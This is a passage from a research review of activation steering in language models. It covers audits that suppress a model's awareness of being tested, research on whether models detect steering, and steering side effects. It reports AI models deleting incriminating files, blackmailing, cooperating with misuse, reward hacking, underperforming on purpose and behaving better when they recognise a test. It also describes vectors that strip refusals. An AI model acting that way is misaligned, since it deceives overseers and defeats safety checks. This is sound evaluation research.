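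As a control, the auditors steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that not every steering vector of that length causes misconduct, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of all features could cause misconduct, ten random ones would include none of them about 6% of the time. The auditors also matched the controls' length to the chosen SAE features but not to the four prompt differences.

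Anthropic chose the steering strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect without serious damage to the text, and excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled. These steps remove obvious damage but could leave subtler damage. In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. With one of the prompt differences subtracted, the model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. It did not reason about the deletion, although the unsteered model usually does reason about its actions when it misbehaves in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the model may have slipped into taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have weakened its reasoning.

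The strongest evidence in the card comes from runs without steering. The auditors collected 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model and measured four of the features in each. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned, weakly but better than chance, even when the auditors measured them on the prompt alone. This suggests that the features have some influence on the model's behavior without steering, although they explain only a small share of the variation in it.

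Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles. It points out that the steered model still misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4. The honeypot comparison is imprecise because a rate of 8 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4–15%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%. Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some of the tests, in which case its unsteered rate understates how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

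### Later system cards

Anthropic used the method again for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 audit used four vectors, each derived from a difference between prompts. Two came from the prompt pairs of Hua and colleagues. For controls, the auditors replaced random SAE features with differences between unrelated sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

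They scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of the activations in the model's middle layer, then steered at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest at which garbled or otherwise odd output stayed negligible. Each addition is about a tenth as long as a typical activation, but the additions can add up because the vectors cover every layer and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the additions at ten middle layers pointed the same way and nothing cancelled them, their sum would be as long as a typical activation.

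Only one of the four vectors clearly affected the model's behaviour; the other three and the controls had much smaller effects. That vector contrasts an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. In automated audits, where another model invents scenarios and probes the model over many turns, subtracting this vector made misaligned behaviour moderately more common. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with harmful system prompts and with users who wanted to misuse it.

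In three scenarios where the model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, misconduct stayed near zero with every vector. Steering also had no clear effect on sycophancy, on helping to deceive a user, or on biology questions where the model might have hidden its abilities.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase in the audits. The model may help with misuse more often in deployment than its ordinary test results suggest. Alternatively, the model may detect suspicious requests partly by checking whether they are tests, and it would do the same with real requests. In that case, steering removes a safeguard that the deployed model keeps, so the audit overstates the risk even if the steered state is entirely natural.

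For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built three new vectors with an automated pipeline and kept the unrelated-sentence controls. Subtracting any of the three from an early version of the model made it mention tests less and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mainly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

One of the new vectors contrasts agents that behave differently when someone is watching with agents that do not. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic argued that its vectors probably did not directly encode good or bad behavior, partly because the prompt pairs never mentioned it. That argument is weaker for this vector, because its prompts describe how an agent behaves.

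Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that, in the experiment with the same three vectors, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes white-box analyses of the model's internals among its checks on the alignment assessment. The executive summary does not mention steering, so readers cannot tell from it whether steering or any particular controls supported the assessment.

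### When unrelated sentences change blackmail rates

The unrelated-sentence control relies on the assumption that a difference in meaning unrelated to ethics should have little effect on ethical conduct. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tested Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Some vectors from unrelated sentences changed the blackmail rate about as much as vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. One came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

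The effects also did not always grow with steering strength, so an audit that tests only one strength could miss an effect or find one that disappears at a slightly higher strength.

Steering towards "bottom shelf" reportedly led the model to blackmail in most cases, while steering towards "top shelf" led it to mention a test often and not to blackmail. If steering had only caused general damage, behavior would more likely have worsened in both directions. The shelf vector may have accidentally overlapped with the model's recognition of tests, which would make it a poor control because it changed what was being studied. Auditors can check for this by measuring how each control affects evaluation awareness and reporting the cosine similarity between the controls and the intended vectors.

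Such overlaps are more likely when a vector comes from a single pair of sentences. Two sentences about shelves differ in their last few words, but their activations also differ in unintended ways, and scaling the vector up to a standard length enlarges these differences too. If the unintended part varies independently between pairs, averaging over 16 pairs cuts its typical length to a quarter. The vector with the largest effect in Opus 4.6 came from a single pair, while the averaged vectors had much smaller effects.

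The GLM-5 result shows that auditors cannot assume an unrelated vector is neutral, but it does not show that Anthropic's controls failed. In Opus 4.6, the unrelated vectors had small effects, and the blackmail rate stayed near zero whichever vector the auditors used. Models may also respond differently to the same kind of steering. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness affected safety behaviour differently across several open reasoning models.

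A better approach is to test many controls and rank the intended vector's effect among theirs. The probability that the intended vector has a larger effect than all $n$ comparable controls by chance is $1/(n+1)$, which is 25% with three controls and 4% with 24.

In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher told the model to underperform on purpose, then steered it along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment. At layer 24, steering changed the model's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points between the two extremes. The change went the opposite way from the prediction, and steering along 24 random directions changed accuracy at least as much, so the size of the change alone would have been misleading.

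### Steering towards automated grading

Even a vector that outperforms its controls may represent something other than its name suggests. One team steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that a script would check the model's answer, and the other said that a person would read and rate it. The team added the vector at every token position in one layer.

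Steering towards the script made the model more likely to let a person die in one scenario and to leak documents in another. In text-based games, the model sought more power and caused more physical harm, but it deceived and manipulated other characters less. It also behaved slightly better in a blackmail scenario.

The researchers suggested that the model adopts different personas depending on who grades it. But their prompts changed two things at once, the grader and the standard. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. In a quick follow-up, another researcher separated the two with four kinds of prompt. Let $MC$ be the average state when a machine checks correctness, $MQ$ when a machine rates quality, and $HC$ and $HQ$ the same for a human. The two directions are

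$$\text{evaluator} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\big]$$

$$\text{criterion} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\big]$$

and they add up to $MC - HQ$, which is the original contrast. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so by this measure it was slightly more about the standard than about the grader.

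The researcher then removed the part of each direction that it shared with the other, and steered with what was left. The table gives results for strong steering towards the human side, then towards the machine side. For the criterion vector, the two sides are quality and correctness, in that order. For the random vector, the signs are arbitrary. The last column shows reward hacking, measured as how far an answer's score under the stated grading rule exceeded its general quality.

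| Vector | Lets a person die | Leaks documents | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Evaluator only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| Criterion only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random, same length | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

For reward hacking, the original interpretation holds up fairly well. The evaluator direction reproduced most of the effect, the criterion direction much less, and the random vector almost none. For leaking documents, the criterion direction accounted for nearly all of the effect, so the result has little to do with whether a machine or a human grades the answer. The random vector also changed the leak rate by 46 percentage points. Although only one random vector was tested, this shows that a direction need not be meaningful to change behavior substantially.

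The same design would suit the vector with the largest effect in Opus 4.6. That vector's prompts differ both in whether the AI is being tested and whether the conversation is simulated. Four prompts, one for each combination, would show which difference matters.

### Checks that separate the explanations

There are three main explanations for why a model misbehaves more when steering suppresses its test awareness. Steering may have revealed how the model behaves in deployment. It may have disrupted the model in general, including its judgement. Or the steering vector may have changed the model's conduct directly, for instance because it carries some of the model's representation of ethics as well as its recognition of tests. The table lists what each explanation predicts for further checks.

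| Check | Deployment behaviour revealed | General disruption | Direct push on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Little change | Similar rise in misconduct | Little change |
| The same vector with its sign reversed | Conduct stays good or improves | Misconduct rises | Conduct improves |
| The same vector where the model already believes the situation is real | Little change | Misconduct rises | Misconduct rises |
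| Vectors built from other prompts about tests | Similar rises if they suppress awareness equally | Rises depend on length | Rises may differ widely |
| A more realistic test without steering | Similar rise | No rise | No rise |

Random vectors, the most common control, can provide evidence against general disruption but cannot separate the other two explanations. Ability tests have the same limit. The GLM-5 team checked that steering did not badly damage the model's performance in mathematics and tool use, which makes general disruption less likely but does not rule out that steering changed the model's conduct directly.

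Steering is more informative when the model already believes the situation is real, because any new misconduct then cannot result from removing its suspicion of a test. Such situations are hard to find for a frontier model, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Auditors could use ordinary conversations, but these rarely offer an opportunity for serious misconduct.

A more realistic test avoids the unnatural state. UK AISI took this approach with a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. The tool is built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing framework. If the unsteered model misbehaves there as often as the steered model does in a contrived test, that strongly supports the steering result. Anthropic also argues for more realistic tests in the Sonnet 4.5 card, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived scenarios is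 not enough to predict how it will behave in real ones.

All of these explanations can contribute to the same result. If steering raises misconduct from 0% to 8% and comparable random vectors raise it to 3%, a rough estimate is that five of the eight percentage points come from something specific to the steering vector. Those five points could come from suppressed awareness, a direct push toward misconduct, or both.

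### What a null result shows

A steered audit that finds no misconduct is reassuring only if steering removed the model's recognition of the test. Anthropic checked this for Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The oracle described activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and a grader checked the descriptions for any sign of test awareness. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common despite falling substantially. A response counted as aware if any of its 50 descriptions suggested awareness, which may produce false alarms. Even so, the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

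Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning face a similar problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on such experiments, suggests that a model may still be aware of a test after mentions of it are removed from its reasoning, which could explain why the edits only partly change its behavior.

Steering may also have had little awareness to remove. On the financial crimes test, for example, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested even without steering. The number of prompts limits the conclusion too, because finding no misconduct on 50 independent prompts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 6%.

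The steering may have been too weak. In the Llama experiment, steering at layer 12, which the researcher had chosen in advance as the main test, changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. It also barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, with a KL divergence of about 0.001, so a stronger vector might have had an effect. Steering can also appear to have no effect if the vector suppresses awareness but makes the model more cautious, since the two changes may cancel out.

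A null result is most convincing when auditors use several vectors and strengths, confirm that unspoken awareness fell to a low level, and show that the same method can expose misconduct in a model organism known to behave differently in deployment. Even then, the model might respond to the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained a model that detected 95.5% of injected vectors for concepts it had not seen in training.

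## Whether models notice that they are being steered

Auditors who steer a model usually assume that the steering vector changes only one thing. If later layers also detect the disturbance to the activations, the steered run contains information that no deployed run has, and the model may respond to it. This could defeat the purpose of suppressing evaluation awareness in an audit, because signs of tampering are good evidence that the model is being tested.

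A model could notice steering in three senses. Its activations could contain a trace that makes the steering detectable. It could say that it detects an intervention, and do so more often with steering than without it. Or it could behave differently because it registered the steering, beyond the vector's direct effect. Researchers have shown internal traces in many models. They have shown verbal reports in some, mostly when the prompt explains the experiment, but have not clearly shown that noticing the steering changes behaviour.

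### Concept injection

In 2025, Anthropic tested verbal reports with a method called concept injection, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average over the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
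3. Add the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

The last condition matters because a steered model could otherwise infer the injection from its own strange text.

With 50 concepts and the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Success peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, at strengths of 2 and 4. With weaker injections the model usually denied detecting anything, and with stronger ones the concept dominated the reply. The vector sometimes influenced a denial. For example, after an injection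 of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

These tests prompt the model to look for an injection, but audits normally do not. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Spontaneous reports may therefore be rare even in a model that can report an injection when asked.

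### Bias, guessing and silent traces

An injection can also make a model say "yes" more often whatever the question. To check for this, researchers ask unrelated questions whose answer is "no". If $\Delta$ is the change that injection causes in the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, the part specific to detection is

$$\Delta_{\text{injection question}} - \Delta_{\text{unrelated questions}}$$

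*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift towards "yes" explained the entire effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1, so this objection does not apply equally to all models.

Models can also detect a disturbance without knowing its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models often guessed common, concrete concepts such as "apple". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images, reported 61% of concept injections, 9% of random injections, and no injections when there were none. The model named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials.

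A model can also fail to report steering that leaves a clear trace in its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about it. They had fixed the text in advance, so only the stored activations could reveal the steering. The probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they converted the states of intermediate layers directly into token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64. The last few layers then suppressed it.

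Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the "yes" rate to 39.9% with an injection but to only 0.8% without one. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so no single prompt reliably shows what a model can detect. Answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points in Qwen, so part of the effect may reflect general uncertainty.

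*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found the same gap between models' answers and their activations on a larger scale. Across eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, the models' answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). A linear probe on the activations was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647.

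Adding a vector changes the state at the steered layer by definition, so a trace there is unsurprising. A trace that persists into later layers is more informative, but detecting it with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this process in Gemma-3-27B, which detected about 39% of injections at layer 37 of 62 and gave no false alarms. The paper uses transcoders to break the MLPs' computation into features and identifies two groups, evidence carriers and gate features. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each responds more strongly as the state moves in a particular direction. Gate features promote the answer "no" by default, and evidence carriers suppress them.

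A toy version with two carriers and one gate shows how this works. If $s$ is the strength of the injection along one direction, let the gate's activation be

$$g(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)\big)$$

Without an injection, the gate is at 1 and the model answers "no". At $s = 1$ or $s = -1$, one of the carriers brings the gate to 0 and the model can answer "yes". The main gate in Gemma behaves similarly, with its activation highest near zero strength and lower on both sides. This helps explain why steering in opposite directions could trigger detection both times, as it did for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts. If a vector only pushed the model towards "yes", reversing it would not also trigger detection.

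Three interventions support the account:

- Returning the top gates to their unsteered values during steered runs cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.
- Copying the gates' steered values into unsteered runs raised false detection to as much as 25.1%.
- Ablating the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activation of the main gate.

When Gemma's reply began with a statement that it had detected a concept, returning the gates to their unsteered values lowered its success rate at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming a concept therefore relies largely on other parts of the network.

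Training after pretraining seems to create the ability to report injections. The pretrained Gemma reported an injection about as often without one as with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Some of this training also seems to suppress reports. Removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

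Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, point out that transcoders only approximate the model and that a second language model had to grade the free-form replies. Their own test uses neither transcoders nor a grading model. They inject a vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or inject nothing, and the model must output the right label or "none". Three models averaged 44–66% correct on trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random, but the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The false alarm rate was sometimes high. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama-3.1-8B reported a position in 87% of runs without an injection.

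They also found that a group of 32 attention heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and that one or two later heads influenced which position it chose. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, ablating whole attention layers had little effect on detection. The tasks may explain the difference, since finding a position requires comparing tokens and giving a yes-or-no answer does not. Both studies rely on patching, so their evidence comes partly from mixed states.

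### Models trained to detect steering

The detector that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to recognise 95.5% of new concepts was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. Before this training, it had recognised 7.9%. They explain with a simple statistical model why detection should be learnable. If natural states vary around their average with covariance $\Sigma$, the signal available to the best possible detector is

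$$\mathrm{SNR} = \lambda \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

In principle, steering is easier to detect the further it departs from natural variation, as measured by the Mahalanobis length of the added vector. If the detector allows 1% false alarms, doubling this length from 1.5 to 3 raises detection from 20% to 75%. In a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, detection rose with similar sharpness, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 94% at strength 2.

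The trained detectors are less general than this ideal. In Gemma, the detection rate was high for vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% for vectors of equal length from principal component analysis. The models were also trained to answer "no" to random vectors, which may partly explain why they failed to detect unfamiliar directions. Such a detector could also miss an auditor's vector if it pointed in an unfamiliar direction.

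Fine-tuning also produces a different subject because, unlike steering, it changes the weights. The table shows how much else changed.

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered without steering | Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 23% |
| Factual questions on which steering produced the intended wrong answer | Qwen2.5-32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| MMLU exam questions | Gemma 2 9B | 73.9% | 51.1% |
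| GSM8K mathematics problems | Gemma 2 9B | 82.8% | 13.0% |

The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to report steering with modest training, but not that the original model notices it. A safety result from the fine-tuned model would be weak evidence about the original.

A lighter change has a similar effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding one trained vector to every run of Gemma-3-27B raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms. The original weights are unchanged, but the permanent extra vector also makes this a different model from the deployed one.

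### Settings with little reported detection

If fine-tuning changes the model being studied, auditors could instead look for settings that steer the original model without the model reporting it. One researcher built a prototype tool for this in 2026. It tries many layers and strengths, discards settings that make the model incoherent or inaccurate, and has a second language model rate how strongly the injected concept appears in open-ended answers such as short stories. To measure detection, it begins the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, then checks whether the model names the right concept.

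On Gemma-3-27B, whether steering could have a strong effect without the model reporting it depended heavily on the concept. For "silk", steering at layer 29 and 85% of the highest strength that left the model coherent gave an effect score of 48.2% and reported detection of 0%. For "garlic", nearly every setting with an effect score above 30% had reported detection above 90%. The results for a third concept, "wrists", were too imprecise to identify a setting with a strong effect and low detection.

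Qwen3-32B named the right concept in one of 14,040 trials, while Gemma averaged 31.6%. This is weak evidence that Qwen fails to notice steering. The strongest effect at any setting was 5.6%, so the steering may have been too weak to notice.

The search covered three harmless concepts and two models, with large margins of error. Each setting usually had thirty trials, and zero correct answers in thirty is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Picking the best of many settings also favours lucky results. The measure depends on a prompted self-report, and a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it, so a score of 0% for silk does not mean that Gemma detected nothing. A high score for garlic is ambiguous too, because a vector that makes the model write about garlic may also make it complete the sentence with "garlic". The researcher had not yet checked the silk setting for an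 internal trace.

### Whether noticing changes conduct

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found behaviour that looks like a response to steering. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered practical questions. In 3.8% of these answers, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. It never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering.

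A control points to a simpler cause, since reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginnings of these off-topic answers, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. After a correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did after ordinary on-topic text of the same length. This remains unexplained, though the wording of the correction may simply be a stronger reminder of the task.

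In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested steering that could not change the visible text. They had models write about two meaningless "zones" without steering, then reprocessed the same text while steering only the passages about one zone towards positive or negative feelings. With steering off again, the models chose between the zones. In five of seven models, more positive steering reliably made the steered zone more attractive. Steering can therefore leave a trace that affects choices after it ends, so an auditor who switches a vector off halfway through a conversation does not get the unmodified model back. But the choices followed the vector's meaning, so the models could have made them without noticing that they had been steered.

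In another experiment, they told OLMo-2-32B that an unspecified "adjustment" might affect its responses and gave it a tool to remove the adjustment. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7% under random vectors, sometimes while denying that it had any experiences. This comes closer to acting on a detected intervention, but the prompt had revealed that an intervention existed, and the model could read its own steered text. The vector was also active when the model chose whether to use the tool, and may have directly made removal more likely.

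Detecting steering does not necessarily help a model resist it. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained as detectors were easier to steer towards wrong answers than they had been before the training. To isolate the effect of detection, researchers would have to block the model's detection of the vector while keeping the vector's direct effect. The gates in Gemma are an obvious place to try this, but returning them to their unsteered values might only stop the model from reporting the steering. The evidence of steering, which is spread over hundreds of thousands of features, could still influence the model's behaviour in other ways.

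## When the steered model is the one deployed

A researcher who steers a model to learn about it wants the result to hold for the unsteered model. If a developer leaves steering on in a product, the product computes $M(x, \hat{h})$ for every prompt, and it matters much less whether the steered model works like the original. If a steering vector makes a model more polite through a hidden pathway, users still get a more polite model. But the developer can no longer rely on safety tests of the original, because those tests measured $M(x, h(x))$.

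### Effects on other behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour changes others. They defined 67 behaviours, such as concision and refusal, and found difference-of-means vectors that reliably controlled 47 to 52 of them in each of three open models. They tried each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, all within a range that left the text intact. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

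On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance does not explain the effects.

Comparing two vectors is a poor way to predict whether steering with one will affect the other's behaviour. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusal, so low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

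Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by using only unsteered runs to estimate how a vector would affect later layers. In 68–78% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked specifically at safety. They used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then measured the change in all the other properties, using 18 datasets in total:

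$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{d=1}^{n} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target. Increases and decreases both count, and larger changes count more heavily. If two scores stay the same and a third moves by 30 points, entanglement is 17 points, while the average change is 10.

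Entanglement was highest for social behaviours such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgements. It exceeded 10% for these in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models. It stayed below 2% for reasoning in every case, so a developer who checked only reasoning scores would have seen almost no entanglement. Some individual changes were much larger. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and steering against hallucination shifted political views 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

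Removing refusal is an attack that most developers would not want in a product, so the results for hallucination and bias are more relevant here. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against answers that contradict the prompt left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

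Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, likewise found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

### Vectors that carry misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model that has not been fine-tuned. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same 6,000 coding prompts, and averaged the difference in activations. They added three times this average to the original model's activations while it processed a prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer.

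The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark that received a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

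In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning did not raise the rate on this benchmark, but the vector derived from fine-tuning did. A vector can therefore be more dangerous than tests of the fine-tuned model suggest.

The size of the vector probably explains part of this. In a separate test of Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 0.3% at the vector's natural size and 37.4% at 2.5 times that size. At five times the natural size, it was 0% because almost none of the answers were coherent.

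Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm depends on where the vector comes from. The evidence is also narrower than the paper's title implies. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the results mainly show that the vectors weakened refusal. Emergent misalignment originally referred to harmful answers to innocent questions, which these benchmarks do not measure.

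### One strength for every input

Researchers often try many steering strengths and report the best result, but a product may have to use one strength for everything. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose a strength on separate calibration data and keep it fixed through three tests.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The intended answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy rises by at least 5 percentage points; results vary little between prompts |
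| Utility | Accuracy on general benchmarks falls by at most 2 percentage points |
| Robustness | The intended answer keeps at least 80% of its average probability under the worst disturbance |

The disturbances include assigning the model a role, relabelling the answer options and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Ding and colleagues tested two steering methods on four older models, using questions about refusal. Of the eight combinations, none passed the control test, four passed the utility test and one passed the robustness test.

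The control result is a serious problem for these methods, because it involves no disturbance. The robustness result is harder to interpret, because the models may have been unable to read the question in Base64. Each question has two options, so guessing gives a probability of about 0.5, and under Base64 all eight combinations fell to between 0.46 and 0.51. The one combination that passed had started at only 0.58, already close to chance. Assigning a role or relabelling the options, which leave the question readable, changed the probability by between −0.05 and +0.13 on refusal, but lowered it by as much as 0.15 on questions about hallucination.

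### Steering only some prompts

A constant vector changes the model's activations on every prompt, including those that need no correction. Conditional methods steer only when a check of the activations suggests it is needed. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) compared both kinds of steering as repairs for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

For each model, they collected 50 prompts that had produced a clearly harmful answer. They had another language model write 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure, and the other half reused its alarming words in an innocent question. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones.

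Three of the four methods tested are conditional. CAST switches a refusal vector on or off, AdaSteer varies its strength according to how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns a scaling meant to preserve ordinary behaviour. The table gives percentages for two of the models, except for the change in MMLU accuracy, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Llama: harmless answered | Llama: MMLU | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Gemma: harmless answered | Gemma: MMLU |
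|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | – | 18.2 | 98.8 | – |
| Constant vector | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.2 | 87.1 | 28.4 | −17.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.1 | 58.5 | 76.8 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.8 | 87.6 | 86.7 | −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.5 | 65.8 | 94.8 | −10.2 |

The constant vector impaired responses to harmless prompts the most. In Gemma, AdaSteer refused as many harmful prompts as the constant vector did but answered three times as many harmless ones. Conditional steering still has side effects that general benchmarks can miss. CAST left Llama's MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, but the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts similar to the harmful ones rose from 3% to 29%.

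Conditional steering also depends on how well its condition separates the prompts that should be steered from those that shouldn't. Siu and colleagues found that it improved the balance between effect and entanglement for refusal, but not for bias. The bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions, so the method steered prompts it should have left alone.

### Activation capping

Activation capping makes the correction depend on how far a state has moved from its usual range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual helpful character. The axis is a difference of means. It is the model's average state when it answers as itself, minus its average state when it fully plays other roles, such as a ghost or a pirate. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a floor, capping replaces the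 state with

$$\hat{h} = h - v \min\big(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

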